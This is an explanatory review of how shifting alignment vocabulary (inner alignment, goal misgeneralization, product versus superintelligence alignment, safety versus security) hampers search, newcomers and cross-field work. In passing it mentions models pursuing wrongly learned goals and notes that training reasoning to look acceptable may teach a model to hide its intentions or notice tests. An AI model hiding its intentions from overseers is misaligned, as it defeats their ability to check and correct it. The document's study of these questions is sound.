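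*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) cites the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues twice, but only among general works on AI safety. It explains that its own term, "goal generalisation", covers a broader problem than the 2022 term, namely predicting how an agent's learned behaviour will carry over to new situations. It does not relate "goal generalisation" to the 2019 terms.

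That omission may make relevant work harder to find. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects and recorded which one they reached first. From these choices they estimated a score for each object, assuming that an agent usually, but not always, goes for the one with the higher score. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Their term "preferences" is close in meaning to Hubinger and colleagues' "behavioral objective". The CoinRun researchers had doubted that idea in 2021, partly because it was unclear how to tell an agent's mistakes from its unusual preferences. Brown and Young's method is one possible way to do this, at least in simple mazes. Someone who knew only the earlier debate would want to read about it but would have no obvious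 word to search for.

The six works that don't mention inner alignment in their discussions of goal misgeneralization are *The Veto Variable* (2026), *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), *Institutional AI* (2026), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The count covers only those discussions, so these works may still cite inner alignment elsewhere. An omission isn't necessarily a failure, because an author who uses "inner alignment" in its narrow sense may reasonably think it irrelevant to an agent that runs no internal search.

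Readers of several of these works can still reach the older literature in two steps. *The Veto Variable*, *Self-Modeling Interventions* and the *International AI Safety Report* cite both 2022 papers, and *Brain-Inspired Planning* discusses the one by Langosco and colleagues. A reader who follows those references will come to mesa-optimization. In this small group, renaming seems to have made the path to the older work longer without cutting it off.

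Newcomers can also learn the older terms first. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches the problem using the terms "inner alignment" and "mesa-optimizers". A physics student who searched for those terms could easily miss papers that use only "goal misgeneralization".

### When a reader finds the paper and misreads it

The original 2019 definition of inner alignment concerned the gap between a mesa-optimizer's objective and the training objective. *AI Deception* begins by assuming that the reward is perfect, and later describes the inner alignment problem as whether the mesa-optimizer's objective matches the intended one. The two definitions are equivalent when the reward is perfect. But suppose designers want a robot to deliver parcels to the loading bay, mistakenly reward it for reaching any door, and the robot's internal search adopts that goal. By the 2019 definition, the robot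 is inner aligned and the fault lies in the reward. A reader who remembered only the later description from *AI Deception* would call the robot inner misaligned, and would therefore misread the 2019 paper.

The meaning of "goal misgeneralization" has also begun to vary. For Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a system misgeneralizes if it stays capable but behaves "as if" it were pursuing the wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* leaves out the condition that the system stays capable. *AI Deception* describes a system that has internalised the wrong objective as a persistent, independent goal, which is a much stronger claim about what goes on inside it. The CoinRun agent clearly fits the "as if" description, but nobody has shown that it has a persistent internal goal. Someone who learned the stronger meaning first could take the CoinRun experiment as proof that it does. Koch and Langosco avoided the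 term "inner misalignment" in 2021 to prevent a very similar mistake.

A formal definition can make a term more precise within one paper while giving the field another meaning for it. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two probabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, its environment and its training objective affect one another. A search for the term will find both papers, but readers must work out whether a result that uses one definition also holds under the other.

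### Does search by meaning solve the problem?

Many search engines can now match documents to queries by meaning, even when the wording differs. They use a language model to turn each document and query into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The model learns to give similar embeddings to passages with similar meanings, and the search engine returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for "agents that stay competent but want the wrong thing" could then find a paper on objective robustness failures that doesn't contain that phrase. Literature tools built on chatbots can also suggest other names for an idea, search for each one and follow up references. These tools can therefore connect older and newer terms without anyone having to compile a list of aliases.

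Such tools should reduce search failures, but this is an inference from how they work, not a measured result for alignment. They will probably do best with names that appeared often in the language model's training text, and worst with new or rarely used ones. A good score on a general test of literature search would not show that they reduce these failures unless the queries and the relevant papers used different names for the same idea. To test this, researchers could take papers that experts consider relevant to one concept, search for them under each of the concept's names and then with a plain description, and count how many appear in the first 20 results of each search.

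The tools can do less about citation failures. They can suggest papers that an author has overlooked, but Brown and Young, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues, already cited the older work. Readers of those papers lack an explanation of how the old terms relate to the new ones, and the authors would still have to decide to include one.

Search by meaning could even make reading failures more common. Passages about the narrow and loose senses of "inner alignment" discuss nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are likely to be close together. A chatbot that summarises the results may combine them into one account without mentioning that the authors meant different things. A tool that checked for differences between the definitions could avoid this, but a match in meaning would not prompt that check.

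### What a proper test would need

Researchers could not measure the damage from renaming by starting with citations alone. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a 1989 exchange of letters, a correspondent remarks that Swanson had found citations and indexing terms of little use for revealing the fish oil connection. A missing citation is evidence of a failure only if the two papers belong together. Experts would have to judge that first, preferably from descriptions with the disputed terms removed, so that the names didn't influence them.

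The test would also need to cover many concepts, recording when each name changed and whether the concept was renamed or split. This distinction matters because after a split, some of the older papers are no longer relevant, and authors are right to stop citing them.

To estimate the effect of renaming, researchers would need to compare renamed concepts with similar ones that kept their names, because most papers receive fewer citations as they age. Suppose half of new papers on a concept cited the older work before a renaming, and only 30 per cent did afterwards. If the share fell from 50 to 40 per cent over the same years for concepts that kept their names, the renaming could explain about 10 of the 20 percentage points. Even that might overstate the effect, since people tend to rename concepts that are already causing confusion, and confusion could reduce citations by itself.

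Someone would also have to read the citations and record how each author describes the relation between the terms, because a simple count would give Brown and Young's passing references to the 2019 paper the same weight as a full explanation. The data would have to include forum posts as well as journals and conferences, or the count would leave out Abdel Sadek and colleagues' reference to the 2019 post that was the source of their maze.

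## What does changing vocabulary cost a newcomer?

Even when new papers cite old ones, someone has to follow the citations and work out which terms match. Newcomers do most of this work because they have the most to read and know the fewest terms. The evidence on how much this hinders them is indirect and comes mostly from experiments on members of the public and biology students.

### Research debt

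Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, start from a trade-off between the effort a writer puts into explaining an idea and the effort readers need to understand it. They call this effort interpretive labour. The writer's effort stays the same however many people read the explanation, but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

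Olah and Carter also consider a group of N researchers who all want to understand one another. Each puts effort a into explaining her own ideas and effort b into understanding each colleague's, for a total of roughly a + bN. The group's total is about aN + bN², so doubling the group roughly quadruples the effort that goes into understanding. They think that at some size this becomes too much, and researchers cope by specialising.

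Whether careful writing saves a group time depends on the group's size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each researcher spends 10 hours writing up her ideas and each colleague then needs two hours to understand them. If she spent 20 hours, each colleague would need only an hour and a half. In a group of ten, each member would spend 10 + 9 × 2 = 28 hours writing and reading if everyone wrote hastily, and 33.5 if everyone wrote carefully. In a group of 100, each would spend 208 hours with hasty writing and 168.5 with careful writing. Careful writing saves time once the group has more than 21 members. A handful of early alignment researchers may therefore have been right to write hastily for each other, even if thousands of later readers would have been better off with more careful posts.

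Olah and Carter think young ideas naturally go through a stage of research debt, when much of this interpretive labour is still undone, just as engineers build rough prototypes. They object when researchers publish the rough version and stop there, because the debt then piles up and the field fragments.

The Alignment Forum tag page *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020) quotes a list of the forms that research debt takes: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise, meaning more papers than anyone can filter. The example given of bad notation is the convention that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. A misleading alignment term would count as the same kind of debt. Replacing it could remove one debt and create another, because somebody would have to explain how the terms in older papers relate to the new one.

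### What extra names add

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the time readers lose to churn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field has 50 terms with an average of 0.6 extra names each, or 30 extra names in total. A reader who needs five minutes to match each extra name to a concept she already knows will spend 150 minutes on matching. For 1,000 readers, that comes to 2,500 hours.

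If a table of old and new names takes 40 hours to compile and reduces the time needed to match each pair to one minute, it will save each reader two hours. Twenty readers will together save the 40 hours it took to compile, and 1,000 readers will save 2,000 hours.

The extra work may fall unevenly on newcomers. The average would also be 0.6 if forty terms had no extra names and ten had three each, but most of the work would then fall on people reading about those ten. Wrongly learned goals are one topic with several extra names.

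Five minutes is also too low an estimate for a term that has split or acquired a second meaning. A newcomer who finds "inner alignment" in a 2021 forum post has to decide whether the writer meant the narrow or the loose sense, then do the same for the next post. The time this takes depends on how many older papers she reads as well as how many names there are.

Two and a half hours isn't much for someone who will spend months learning a field, but the calculation includes only the time of readers who notice that two names refer to the same thing. Readers who don't notice commit the jangle fallacy, assuming that the different names refer to different things. Mistakes and discouragement may well harm newcomers more than the lost hours do.

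### Experiments on technical words

Research on discouragement has mostly involved members of the public. For *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020), 650 adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read a version full of technical terms, and the rest read one in plain language. In the paragraph on surgical robots, the technical version mentioned "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version described movements that were "more precise and less shaky" (Ohio State University, *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics*, 2020). Some participants could also hold the cursor over a technical term to see it defined in the plain version's words.

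People who read the technical version found it harder to read and felt less interested in science and less well informed about it. Offering them definitions did not make the text feel easier.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports other results from the same participants. On a seven-point scale of how easy the text felt, readers gave it an average of 4.57 with technical terms and 5.27 without, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The estimated effect on their opinions was much smaller. By making the text harder and readers more resistant to it, technical terms lowered support for the technologies by about 0.08 of a point, also on a seven-point scale.

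This experiment doesn't show that definitions are useless. Bullock and colleagues did not measure whether people understood what they read. Participants saw a definition only if they moved the cursor over the term. One item on the scale of ease was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition is unlikely to make a new word feel familiar.

Trainee researchers also have more reason to persist than people filling in an online survey. To study motivation, Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, gave 393 people in the United States texts on COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy in the first weeks of the pandemic. Technical terms lowered ease ratings by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, but had no significant effect for COVID-19. They conclude that technical words don't put off people who badly want the information.

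They used the urgency of the topic as a stand-in for motivation, though, and the pandemic's vocabulary may have been more familiar from the news. The difference between the COVID-19 and flood results was not quite statistically significant. If motivation does make jargon less discouraging, the results for members of the public probably overstate how much technical terms discourage alignment trainees, who have chosen to learn the subject. Shulman considers jargon appropriate for scientific audiences, according to Ohio State University.

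Students are a closer comparison, because they have to learn the terms and then use them. McDonnell, Barker and Wieman (2015), in *Concepts first, jargon second improves student articulation of understanding*, compared two sections of a first-year biology course, each with about 230 students. Before a class on DNA, one section read a textbook passage. The other read the same passage with everyday phrases in place of the new terms, then learned the terms at the start of class. The same instructor taught both sections and tested them at the end of class. Among the 42 students compared from each section, those who began with everyday phrases gave 2.5 times as many correct arguments on one written question and 1.5 times as many on the other. The two groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions.

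McDonnell and colleagues think students had less to hold in mind at once when they learned the concepts separately from the vocabulary. Another explanation is that the everyday phrases contained useful information. The plain passage replaced "purine" and "pyrimidine" with "large base" and "small base", and one written question was about what happens when the wrong bases pair up. In their answers, 22 students who had read the plain passage mentioned the size of the bases or the distance between the strands, compared with 13 of the others. The two groups were nearly equal, at 25 and 23, in mentioning the forces that hold the molecule together, which the names of the bases don't reveal. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because it had so few students and tested them on the same day. Either way, it suggests that an alignment course could describe the delivery robot and the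 green door before introducing any names for the robot's failure.

People can also be wrong about which words they know. *Identifying Troublesome Jargon in Biology* asked 263 second-year students whether they understood various terms from their courses, and then asked for definitions. On average, 81 per cent of students claimed to understand a given term, but only about 40 per cent of the definitions were completely correct. The students judged their knowledge least accurately for terms they had met many times and for words with a different everyday meaning, such as "adaptation". No one claimed to understand "epitope", the part of a molecule that an antibody recognises. The students were volunteers, about 16 per cent of those enrolled, so the exact percentages may not hold for their classmates.

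If the same is true of alignment trainees, an unfamiliar word may do less harm than a familiar word with a new meaning. A newcomer who meets "mesa-optimizer" knows she has to look it up, but if she has seen "outer alignment" before, nothing warns her when a writer uses it in its other sense. Everyday words such as "goal", "reward" and "value" carry the same risk. Arbital's *Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)* asked contributors to create a page for any word that readers could mistake for ordinary English, and gave "value" as an example.

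Technical words can also make a poor explanation seem better than it is. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some tested circular explanations, such as that some candy gives off light when crushed because crushing candy can produce light. Participants found this explanation more satisfying, but no easier to understand, when it included a phrase about colliding "charged leptons". In another experiment, made-up words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect. Technical words made complete explanations harder to understand and did not improve their ratings.

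Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical words fill it. "The agent ignored the coin because it was inner misaligned" is nearly circular if the speaker uses the term loosely, because it then means little more than that the agent learned the wrong goal. A trainee could easily mistake it for an explanation of the cause. In one experiment, asking participants to write their own explanations lowered their ratings of circular explanations that contained jargon. Tabooing a word takes a similar effort, so it may help in the same way.

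These experiments compare technical words with plain ones, or study how well people know a single set of terms. They don't test the effect of changing terminology, which leaves a newcomer to alignment with several technical names for one idea. Researchers could test that effect directly by giving two groups of trainees the same papers, one group with the original terms and the other with terms made consistent across the papers, then comparing how long each group took and how many concepts it wrongly merged or separated.

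### What newcomers report

In 2026 a master's student posted *An AI Safety Glossary for Fellows, Students, and Newcomers* on LessWrong, after compiling it to prepare for an entrance test for MATS, an AI safety research training programme. The student could not find a single resource that explained all the terms simply and listed the right papers. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited, which is a reason for caution about the student's account but doesn't show that it is false.

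The glossary covers 20 topics. It gives "specification gaming" as another name for "reward hacking", a term whose meaning forum writers dispute. Its explanation of "goal misgeneralization" mentions none of the earlier names, so a newcomer who learned the field's vocabulary from it could read current papers but would probably not recognise goal misgeneralization in a post from 2020.

Another compiler posted *EA Glossary* on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the alignment community. The compiler says newcomers may avoid asking what a term means in case they seem incompetent or not part of the group. If so, experienced researchers will tend to underestimate how much confusion their vocabulary causes. These accounts come from two people who had already decided that a glossary was worth writing, so they can't show how common the difficulty is.

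### "Against jargon" and the reply to it

*Against jargon* (2017) is an essay on the costs of new terms. It uses "jargon" for a new term whose costs outweigh its benefits in a given context, so the same word can be jargon in a speech and a useful term between lawyers. The essay lists six costs:

- People have to learn the term before they can join the community.
- Outsiders may find it alienating.
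- Members and outsiders find it harder to talk to each other.
- A vague idea can seem precise because it has a name.
- Whoever coins the term gets undue ownership of an idea that people already had.
- An unimportant idea can seem important because it has a name.

The essay illustrates the question of ownership with an invented word. If someone coins "glopping" to mean debating while one participant is emotional or defensive, the advice to avoid glopping will sound new, and people will then feel obliged to mention the word whenever they give advice that anyone could have given before.

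The essay accepts that technical terms also have benefits. A short name saves time and lets people build on a concept. It can even help a newcomer by showing that there is something to learn. The reply to complaints about jargon is that these benefits are large, while looking up a word takes a few minutes.

Learning a technical term often seems to save a newcomer more time than it takes. Suppose a paper mentions goal misgeneralization 50 times. Writing "a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal" each time would add 550 words, or about two minutes of reading. If looking up the term takes five minutes, a newcomer makes up that time by her third such paper.

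The reply is weaker as a defence of renaming. The old name was already short, so a new one saves no further time, and each reader has to look up another term. Renaming therefore needs some other justification, usually that it prevents confusion. The reply also assumes that people know when to look something up. The example of the biology students suggests that they often don't, and someone who does look up an overloaded term may find only one of its meanings.

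*Against jargon* suggests making a new term as close as possible to a common description of the idea. "Emotionally charged debating" is longer than "glopping", but people will roughly understand it the first time they hear it. By this standard, "goal misgeneralization" is better than "mesa-optimizer", although a newcomer still needs to know that "generalization" refers to how a system behaves in new situations.

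Knowing the terms isn't enough to understand the concepts. *Online and clicker quizzing on jargon terms* reports that giving biology students short quizzes on technical terms before the lectures that used them improved their later exam results on questions about definitions, but not on questions about concepts. Similarly, a trainee who has memorised a glossary may be able to define inner alignment without being able to say whether a particular robot has an inner alignment problem.

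### Distillation

Olah and Carter's proposed remedy is distillation, which means reworking research to make it easier to understand. A good distiller often has to change the idea itself, by finding a better analogy or a clearer way to divide it up. They think this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. When they wrote, almost nobody distilled research as a job, which they blamed mainly on a lack of career paths and recognition.

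Alignment researchers do write distillations. Raemon's tag page links to accounts of several difficult research programmes, along with a post titled "Call For Distillers". The list is evidence of interest in distillation, but not of how much it helps readers.

Frequent changes in terminology make distillations less worth writing. Suppose a distillation takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader two hours. After 50 readers, it will have saved as much time as it took to write. If 30 people read it each year and the field changes its terms after one year, it will have saved only 60 hours before somebody has to revise it. The revision may be quick if the field has only renamed its concepts, but if the concepts themselves have changed, the distiller may have to start again.

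Distillers can also add to the changes in terminology, because explaining an idea more clearly often seems to require dividing it up differently and naming the new parts. The forum writer who coined "on-distribution alignment", for example, was trying to clarify the vocabulary. A distiller can limit the confusion by keeping the existing name where the concept hasn't changed and, where it has, adding a note on how the new term relates to the old one.

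### Explanations from language models

A newcomer can now ask a language model to explain a paper, suggest other names for a concept, or restate a definition in plain words. This could cut the time spent on each name from five minutes to a few seconds. It also lets people ask basic questions without worrying about how they look to colleagues. But a model won't always be available. The MATS test the student was preparing for did not allow AI help, so candidates had to know the terms already.

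A more serious risk is that a model will blend the old and new senses of a term, because its training text probably includes both. It may also do this when it summarises search results. Suppose a newcomer asks what inner misalignment is. A model might define it in the narrow sense, as a mesa-optimizer having the wrong objective, and then give the CoinRun agent as an example, which fits only the loose sense. Neither part would look odd, but the newcomer would take the CoinRun agent for a confirmed mesa-optimizer. If Cruz and Lombrozo's results apply here, the technical words might make her less likely to notice that something was missing.

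To test how often models make this mistake, researchers could pick terms whose meanings have changed, ask models what each meant in a particular paper, and have experts check the answers against the paper's own definition. The test would need to include ordinary short questions as well as carefully worded ones, because a newcomer who doesn't know that a term has two senses won't ask which one applies.

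Readers who know that a term has more than one definition can ask a language model about it more safely if they give it the paper, ask it to quote the paper's definition, and only then ask how that definition differs from others. This takes longer than asking a quick question but much less time than reading the whole literature, and the reader can check the quotation against the paper.

Even a correct answer from a model helps only the person who asked for it. Olah and Carter stress that research debt includes the lack of a public version of ideas that some people have already digested. If 1,000 newcomers each ask a model to match the same 30 old names to new ones, each has to judge whether the answers are right. If one of them checks the answers against the papers and publishes the result, the other 999 can use it.

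## Do shifting terms shut out other fields and mark insiders?

Ethicists, safety engineers and officials who consult alignment papers may not expect to learn new words, as newcomers to the field do, and many of them already use "alignment" and "safety" in other senses. Changing terms could keep these people out by accident, or because insiders like having words that outsiders don't know. Different groups clearly mean different things by the same words, but whether the words cause the distance between the groups is much less clear. The best evidence that people use jargon to impress comes from outside alignment.

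### What each group wants to align

Jha and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what should be aligned and with what. Their three ideals give different answers to both questions.

| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that people can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
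| Social Judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals that very powerful future systems pursue | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

A video recommendation system that maximises clicks is aligned by the standard of Task Reliability if its developers wanted clicks. If it also makes its users addicted or more hostile to each other, it is misaligned by the standard of Social Judiciousness. The two judgements are compatible, but people who don't realise they are using different standards will think they disagree about the system.

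Real conflicts between the ideals arise partly because researchers respond to different dangers. People who fear a takeover worry about systems that are very good at pursuing the wrong thing. Many complaints about social harm concern systems that aren't good enough, such as predictive-policing software that has learned biased associations from its data. A better understanding of its situation may keep a model from making some errors, but it may also help a model with bad goals notice when people are testing it.

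Conflicts also arise because checking that a system does one thing people want is easier than checking that it avoids everything they don't want. Training can raise a model's mathematics scores but also make it invent facts more often. Jha and colleagues say this happened with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks bad to users may make it more pleasant to use, but may also teach it to hide its intentions.

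Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Keep policy goals, such as protecting human work, separate from the technical properties that researchers study.
- Acknowledge disagreements about method, especially about how much speculation is acceptable.
- State what is being aligned and with what, and give different kinds of alignment their own conference tracks and reviewers.
- Use narrower terms where possible, such as "preference alignment" for experiments on the apparent preferences of present models.
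- Explain the differences to policymakers and the public.

The last recommendation has practical consequences. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to appropriate tools for evaluating models, but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between the ideals. An official worried about discrimination could therefore get an audit that tests whether a model can copy itself.

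The recommendation for narrower terms adds to the changes in terminology, because "preference alignment" is one more term to learn. Splitting the term this way does less damage than most splits because the new term contains the old word. Someone who searches for "alignment" will still find it, and the added word shows that the meaning is narrower.

Jha and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that a single ideal of alignment covers all three aims, or else the disagreements are only about values. They reply that no single ideal can include two aims if the same action promotes one and harms the other. That seems too strong, because doctors have a useful general concept of health even though a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys. Their reply about values is more convincing. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one mostly do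 so because they think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.

Another objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several of them. For example, removing dangerous or biased material from training data may reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover without making the model much less useful. They say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly compatible needs to argue for it, and they have found no such argument in the published literature. But they don't show that conflicts are common.

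The remaining objection is that claims about a field's vocabulary need support from surveys or citation counts. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers must know which meanings to distinguish before they can count them. This is a good reason to do the conceptual work first, but the size of the problem remains unknown. Jha and colleagues suggest testing, for instance, whether training that stops a model from inventing facts also improves the abilities it would need to deceive people.

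### Product alignment and superintelligence alignment

Some alignment researchers think outsiders have taken over their word. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (plex, 2026, on LessWrong) argues that "alignment" originally meant working out how to build minds that would still be good for the world if they became far more capable than people. AI companies and many safety researchers now use it for the much easier task of getting a system to do roughly what its users ask. An obedient system might help somebody build another AI that breaks its safeguards. The obedient system would then be aligned as a product, but not in the original sense.

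According to plex, product alignment gets more attention because it suits the companies' expertise, gives quick experimental results, makes money and is easier for funders to judge. People who hear about progress on "alignment" may then wrongly assume that researchers are solving the harder problem.

Readers disagreed about where to draw the line. One asked what an aligned model should do if researchers in a sealed laboratory needed it to write an attack so they could study defences. Another argued that society could monitor AI development as it monitors nuclear weapons, and the model itself would then not have to prevent every misuse. A third pointed out that Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse some requests, which goes beyond doing what users ask.

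They also disagreed about the names. One commenter preferred "local" and "asymptotic" alignment. A system is locally aligned if its good behaviour carries over within a known range of conditions. It is asymptotically aligned if people can reasonably expect to become less uncertain about its alignment as it does more work. plex added a note to the post saying that these terms were clearer and more cooperative, though less catchy. Another reader wanted "global" instead of "asymptotic", and a third suggested contrasting "tool AI" with "autonomous AI".

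A single post and its comments produced four pairs of names, and they don't all mark the same distinction. Whether an AI is a tool or acts autonomously depends on how people use it, while asymptotic alignment depends on how they can expect it to develop. An engineer who came across these pairs in separate papers couldn't easily tell which were synonyms.

One commenter regretted that the field had stopped talking about "friendly" superintelligence, saying that "alignment" had made it easier to settle for small, local solutions. Another replied that people would probably have weakened the meaning of "friendly" too, or confused it with its everyday meaning. If so, a new name will protect the original concept only for a while, because companies can benefit from applying any respected word to their products.

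### What engineers mean by "safety"

Alignment researchers have also given new meanings to terms from other fields. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI researchers confuse safety with value alignment. In engineering, a system requirement describes what a system must do to meet people's needs, and a safety requirement limits the harm it may cause in the process. Khlaaf considers value alignment a kind of system requirement because it concerns what people want the system to do.

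Her example is a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross into another lane if this would make other road users brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane by forcing other drivers to brake hard would do what its designers asked and still be unsafe.

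Khlaaf thinks the confusion allows developers to neglect safety by treating a system that works as intended as safe. Developers could answer that they define alignment to include preventing harm. She replies that complex systems cause unexpected harm even when their specifications are good, so somebody still has to assess the risks separately. Her argument is strongest against Task Reliability and weaker against the original meaning that plex defends, which requires a good outcome for the world, not just a system that does what it was asked.

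Khlaaf also describes how some AI researchers have misapplied a method from another field, failure modes and effects analysis, to AI models. Engineers use it to work out how hardware parts might fail, and it relies on measured rates of random failure, such as how often a component wears out. Software fails because of flaws in its design, which the method is not meant to find. Khlaaf blames the mistake partly on the separation between communities and partly on knowledge that safety practitioners take for granted.

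Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, also want to restore an established distinction, but they draw it differently. For them, AI safety concerns unintended harm and AI security concerns deliberate attacks. They compare the two to ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a number calculated from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental errors. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

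According to Lin and colleagues, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* blurs this distinction by including malicious use under "safety". They trace the broad usage to early writers on superintelligence, who were more concerned with protecting humanity from powerful AI in general than with defending computers from attackers.

Lin and colleagues define safety and security differently from Khlaaf. She defines safety as protecting the outside world from a system, and security as protecting the system from the outside world. Suppose a government uses an accurate face-recognition system to hunt down its critics. Khlaaf would count this as a safety problem, because her definition includes harm that results from a system's intended purpose. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, it isn't clearly a safety or a security problem, because the harm is intended and nobody has attacked the system. An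 official who learned one set of definitions would misread a report that used the other.

### How experts ranked the problem

Gekker and colleagues reached their ranking of AI security projects, with a standard taxonomy of terms in ninth place for cost-effectiveness, in several steps. They began by interviewing five experts and drawing up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts added their own ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others then estimated how much effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing work on it. The formula for cost-effectiveness was:

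average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

Gekker and colleagues converted importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. On this scale, the taxonomy averaged 15.2, well below the 35.2 of the tenth most important project. Its place on the cost-effectiveness list is therefore due in large part to how little effort it would take and how little work already exists.

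The taxonomy's place in the top ten also depends heavily on one person's score. The published average and spread of the scores imply that ten people rated the taxonomy and only one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, the average would have fallen to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness score from 0.51 to about 0.21. The next project scored 0.48, so the taxonomy would have dropped out of the top ten. The ranking shows that some experts consider clearer terminology a cost-effective improvement, but it is weak evidence that the field as a whole considers it a priority.

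### Are safety and ethics researchers separate?

If different vocabularies keep groups apart, their members should rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such a gap between safety and ethics researchers in 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

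Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties in a network of 4,564 people were within safety or within ethics. With two groups of similar size, about half the ties would be within a group by chance. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both, then scored each author by combining the scores of their papers. The network connects people who wrote a paper together and leaves out authors with only one paper in the collection.

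Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, and found that 88.1 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results count authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. This concentration therefore comes almost entirely from some people having many co-authors, and has little to do with a divide between safety and ethics.

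Their measurements of distance are also mixed. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. But such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly easier to connect to safety authors than to each other.

Roytburg and Miller's labelling method probably inflates the 83.1 per cent figure. Any two co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both their scores. An author with only safety papers can't have written one with an author who has only ethics papers, because that paper would need to be both, so any tie between the groups must involve someone with a mixed record. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this bias, because it breaks the connection between a shared paper and its authors'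 scores. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

The study also can't show that vocabulary caused the separation, because Roytburg and Miller used vocabulary to define the groups. Their safety keywords include "value misalignment" and their ethics keywords include "algorithmic bias". If ethics researchers switched from the second phrase to the first, their papers would count as safety research even if their work stayed the same.

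Other causes are at least as plausible. The groups have different conferences, funders and university departments, and they disagree about which harms are most urgent. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They left out preprints, and their conference data don't include forum posts, so they missed many of the places where alignment researchers write.

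Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work, since an ethicist can read and use a safety paper without ever writing one with its authors. Jha and colleagues describe Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence about citations, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately avoided citation data.

Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and review panels with members from both fields, while Jha and colleagues want separate pools of reviewers and call plans to unify the fields premature. With separate pools, reviewers would know the terms used in the papers they judge, but authors would have less reason to explain those terms to anyone else.

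Researchers could test the effect of vocabulary by writing two versions of several abstracts, one in the language of safety research and one in the language of ethics, and asking reviewers from both fields to rate them. If reviewers found the versions in their own field's vocabulary clearer and more relevant, the wording itself would be contributing to the gap between the fields.

### Jargon and citations

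Some evidence from outside alignment suggests that papers with more jargon reach fewer people. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized Terminology Reduces the Number of Citations of Scientific Papers*, studied 21,486 articles on caves. Cave research draws on many disciplines, and its researchers often disagree about terms. Articles with a higher proportion of specialised words in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations, so Martínez and Mammola advise using such words only in the parts of a paper where they are unavoidable.

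Their title says that specialised terminology "reduces" citations, but they compared existing papers and did not run an experiment. A paper on a narrow subject needs more specialised words and has fewer potential readers, so it might receive few citations however its authors worded it. Authors who write clearly may also, for example, have more experience or better-known colleagues. A newsletter's editors could get stronger evidence by sending subscribers the same paper under a technical or a plain title, chosen at random, and counting how many opened each version.

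Martínez and Mammola also measured how much jargon authors used, not how often it changed. A field can change its terms without using more of them, as when researchers replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization". The cave study suggests that both phrases might put off outsiders, but it can't show whether the change put off more of them.

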